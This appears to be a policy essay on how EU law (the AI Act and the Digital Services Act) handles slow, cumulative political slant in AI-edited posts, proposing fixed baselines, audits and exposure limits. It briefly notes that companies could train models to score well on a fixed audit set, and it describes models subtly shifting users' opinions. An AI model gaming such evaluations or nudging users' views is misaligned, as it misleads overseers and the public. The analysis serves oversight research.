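The AI Act gives companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" extra duties to evaluate their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. It presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Most large developers have signed the Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It also lists features that help make a risk systemic. One is the speed at which harm can arrive, which favours attention to sudden harms, but others are compounding effects and damage that is hard to reverse.

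The DSA puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, they must assess the systemic risks of their services, including foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and elections, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. They have to do this even if nothing has gone wrong, so the DSA suits slow harms better than most AI rules do.

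### Ten million slightly altered posts

Suppose a platform with 60 million EU users offers a button that improves posts. In one year the button edits ten million posts about housing. The edits move the average post 0.01 towards 0 on a scale from 0 (against rent caps) to 1 (in favour). They contain no false statements, nobody at the company wanted the shift, and no user complains.

Tsirtsis and colleagues found leans like this in all nine models they tested, and they conclude that EU law would probably not cover such a case. The AI Act requires developers to document how they test their models, but it isn't clear whether they have to test for slanted edits. The Act's preamble gives examples of systemic risk, such as illegal, false or discriminatory content. The high-risk rules cover AI whose intended purpose is to influence elections or voting, which isn't the purpose of a button for improving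 posts. The Act also requires some publishers to label AI text about matters of public interest, but the researchers doubt this would usually apply to platforms.

The extra duties for systemic risk might not apply to the model behind the button. The version of Gemma 3 that the researchers examined most closely has 12 billion parameters, and by the usual rule of thumb its training took about 9 × 10²³ calculations, less than a tenth of the threshold. The Act also defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and this risk hardly fits that definition if a small model can shift posts just as well.

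Another part of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal or purposefully manipulative techniques that aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, and are likely to cause significant harm. The preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time. But ordinary rewording is neither subliminal nor purposefully manipulative, and a regulator would also have to show that people acted differently and that significant harm was likely to follow.

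### A stronger reading of the Digital Services Act

Tsirtsis and colleagues also doubt that judges would treat the button as a systemic risk under the DSA. Nobody has shown that such edits harm civic discourse or change votes, and biased text doesn't have to be false or misleading.

The law's text addresses both points. Platforms must assess effects that are "actual or foreseeable," so they can't wait for proof that harm has occurred. The law lists civic discourse separately from illegal content, and an effect on civic discourse can count even if the content involved is true. The preamble suggests considering how many people a risk could affect and how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation. A slow, widespread influence could reach many people and be hard to reverse, even if it barely affects any one person. Platforms must also assess a new feature before launching it if it is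 likely to have a critical impact on these risks.

Another argument relies on freedom of expression and media pluralism, which the DSA also protects. In *Centro Europa 7 v. Italy* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights held that formal access to broadcasting isn't enough, because democracy needs programmes that reflect the variety of opinions in society. *Epistemic Subordination* (Abiri and Towfigh, 2026) cites the case to support a broad idea of pluralism. A judge might extend the court's reasoning from television to platforms, though the button still leaves supporters and opponents of rent caps free to post.

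A regulator would find "negative" the hardest requirement to meet, because it would have to explain why a shift of 0.01 makes public debate worse, not just different. Probably the best explanation is that users asked for better wording and got a slightly different opinion, so the debate no longer accurately reflects what people think. That seems enough to require the platform to test the button. It may not be enough to make the platform remove such a small lean, because the law requires only reasonable and proportionate measures. Grok's lean would be easier to deal with than one that arises in a model's training, because X could change the guideline that causes most of it.

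In practice, the Commission has tended to act after scandals. In December 2024 it opened proceedings against TikTok over election risks, days after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election. In January 2026 it began investigating whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok, after people used Grok to make sexualized images of real people. Both companies already had to assess these risks before the scandals, but a slanted editing button might never cause the kind of scandal that prompts the Commission to act.

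Tsirtsis and colleagues also doubt that the EU will enforce its rules firmly in the current geopolitical climate. Major platforms have withdrawn from a voluntary commitment to support an independent body on data access for researchers. Still, the European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

### Why incidents and thresholds miss slow change

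Under the AI Act, serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code of Practice gives companies two days to make a first report of a serious disruption and ten days to report a death. Those deadlines start when a company learns that its model was involved in an event, which never happens in the case of the editing button.

Outsiders may not notice a slow change either. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* points out that a newspaper's competitors can read and criticize a slanted story. People usually read chatbot answers in private, so two users who get the same slanted answer may never compare what they read.

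It is also hard to hold anyone responsible. Capability thresholds concern what one model can do, but several companies' models lean in similar directions, and they need only an ordinary ability to write to do so. If five companies each contribute a fifth of a shift in public opinion, each can argue that correcting its own model would change little.

Abiri and Towfigh describe a similar problem in discrimination law. A court can strike down a diploma requirement because the court can identify the requirement and compare its effects with those of a neutral process. But a language model's output comes from billions of parameters, and its training text is not a neutral standard for comparison. They argue that the law should therefore regulate how companies build models, because later adjustments change a model's output without changing what it learned in training. Their argument underrates those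 adjustments, because readers see only the output.

The standard of comparison can move as well. Suppose a company compares each new model with the previous one and accepts any shift of up to one point on a 100-point scale. Ten successive models could each shift 0.8 points in the same direction and pass, for a total of eight points. Comparing each model with what people write now might not help, because people may have adopted the models' views or phrasing.

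### Measuring against a fixed baseline

Companies already use fixed baselines to assess weapons risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* measures how much a model helps a novice make a known weapon by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a hypothetical world that has only the best models of 2023. Without a fixed date, each model might be compared with the one before and look only slightly more dangerous.

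Auditors could use the same approach for opinion. They would keep a set of human-written posts, have every new model edit them, and score the results with the same program each time. If the limit were a shift of one point from the original model, the company in the example would fail with its second new model, which has shifted by 1.6 points.

These tests need not be large. Suppose the shifts from individual edits have a standard deviation of 0.2, twenty times the average shift of 0.01. A sample of about 3,100 independent edits would give auditors an 80% chance of detecting the average shift at the usual 5% significance level. Auditors could therefore find a lean in a model fairly easily, even if no reader could see it in one post.

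A fixed set of posts would go out of date as debates changed, and companies could train their models to do well on it. Statistical agencies keep price indexes current by replacing some of the goods they track and linking the new series to the old one. Auditors could replace posts in the same way and keep some of them secret.

Companies could also build a response to such a trend into their frameworks. Anthropic already uses a trend in its threshold for the pace of AI progress, which compares the current pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research. The company has also committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months, so it could include the results of an opinion test in those reports without creating a new procedure.

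*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* recommends simulations with many AI agents to test how well institutions cope with AI models, which measuring the models alone wouldn't show. For example, a city could simulate a consultation in which most residents use AI to write their comments, and check whether officials can still tell what people want.

### Limits on total exposure

Environmental rules often set separate limits for short-term and long-term exposure. The World Health Organization recommends that fine particles in the air average no more than 15 micrograms per cubic metre over a day and 5 over a year. A city that averaged 14 every day would meet the daily guideline, but its annual average would be almost three times the recommended level. Most AI rules address sudden harms but have no equivalent of the annual limit for small harms that add up over time.

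An annual limit for editing tools could apply to the average shift per post multiplied by the number of posts. The platform's button would score 0.01 × 10 million, or 100,000. A small forum whose tool shifted 100,000 posts by 0.05 each would score 5,000. A limit on the shift per post would restrict the forum more, even though the platform's total is 20 times as large. It would be better to count readers as well as posts, if the platform released the numbers.

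Unlike particles, shifts in opinion can cancel out when they go in opposite directions. A company could meet an overall limit with a model that leaned left on housing and right on crime, so each topic would need its own limit. A more serious problem is that particle limits draw on decades of research linking exposure to illness and death, and no comparable research exists for slanted text. For now, a measure of total exposure would be more useful for choosing which systems to audit first than for deciding which ones to penalize.

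### Researchers' access and published leanings

The DSA allows approved researchers to request data from the largest platforms to detect and understand systemic risks. They don't have to prove that a harm exists before studying it, which matters here because Tsirtsis and colleagues find that such proof is missing. To study the button, researchers would need the original posts, the edited versions and the number of people who saw each. Private drafts could be sensitive, but the platform could run the researchers' analysis on its own servers and release only totals. A chatbot that isn't part of a large platform or search engine may fall outside these rules.

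A more modest proposal is to publish models' political leanings. Companies already do some of this. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias. ChatGPT reportedly handled 2.5 billion messages a day that summer, so up to 250,000 responses a day could still have shown such signs. A test that looks for visibly biased answers could miss a very slight lean across all answers. A useful test would also have to cover edits and summaries.

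### Who would judge diversity

A regulator that decided which viewpoints were missing from AI answers would gain influence over the public agenda. The United States had a similar problem with the Fairness Doctrine, which from 1949 to 1987 required broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Bill Ruder, an official in the Kennedy administration, later said that Democrats had used the doctrine to harass right-wing stations, hoping the cost of complaints would make them give up. The Federal Communications Commission abandoned the doctrine after concluding that it discouraged stations from covering controversies at all.

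Neutrality rules for AI can be political too, because each government can choose which ideologies to single out. In July 2025, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of ideological neutrality. The order singled out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that the models should exclude.

One reply is that somebody already makes these choices. X wrote the guideline that tilted Grok, and *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* argues that governments that buy AI models also import the developers' values, especially when those governments lack the skill to change the default settings. This is a good argument for outside scrutiny but a weak one for a powerful regulator, because people can leave X, and X, unlike such a regulator, can't fine a competitor for its opinions.

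Some rules don't require anyone to decide which views deserve more space. The editing button should preserve the meaning of a user's post, so an auditor only has to compare the edited version with the original. The Grok audit compared how the chatbot treated opposing posts. That works for abortion, but equal support would be a poor standard for posts about whether vaccines cause autism. Missing topics are the hardest case because someone has to decide what a complete answer about rent caps, for example, would include.

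Regulators could also require publication without setting a target. Several independent groups could choose their own topics and publish competing scores, so no single group would control the choice of topics. Trump's order similarly lets developers comply by disclosing a model's instructions and test results. But published scores help only if customers, journalists or the companies respond to them.

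A panel of ordinary citizens could draw up a list where one is needed. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* describes experiments in which representative samples of the public helped write the principles for an AI model. These models did about as well on safety as models with principles written by the developer, and showed less bias. Countries could hold separate panels and reach different conclusions. A panel on housing would probably include some tenants, who might well think of eviction. But the panel would be slow, and whoever chose its questions would still have some control over the agenda.
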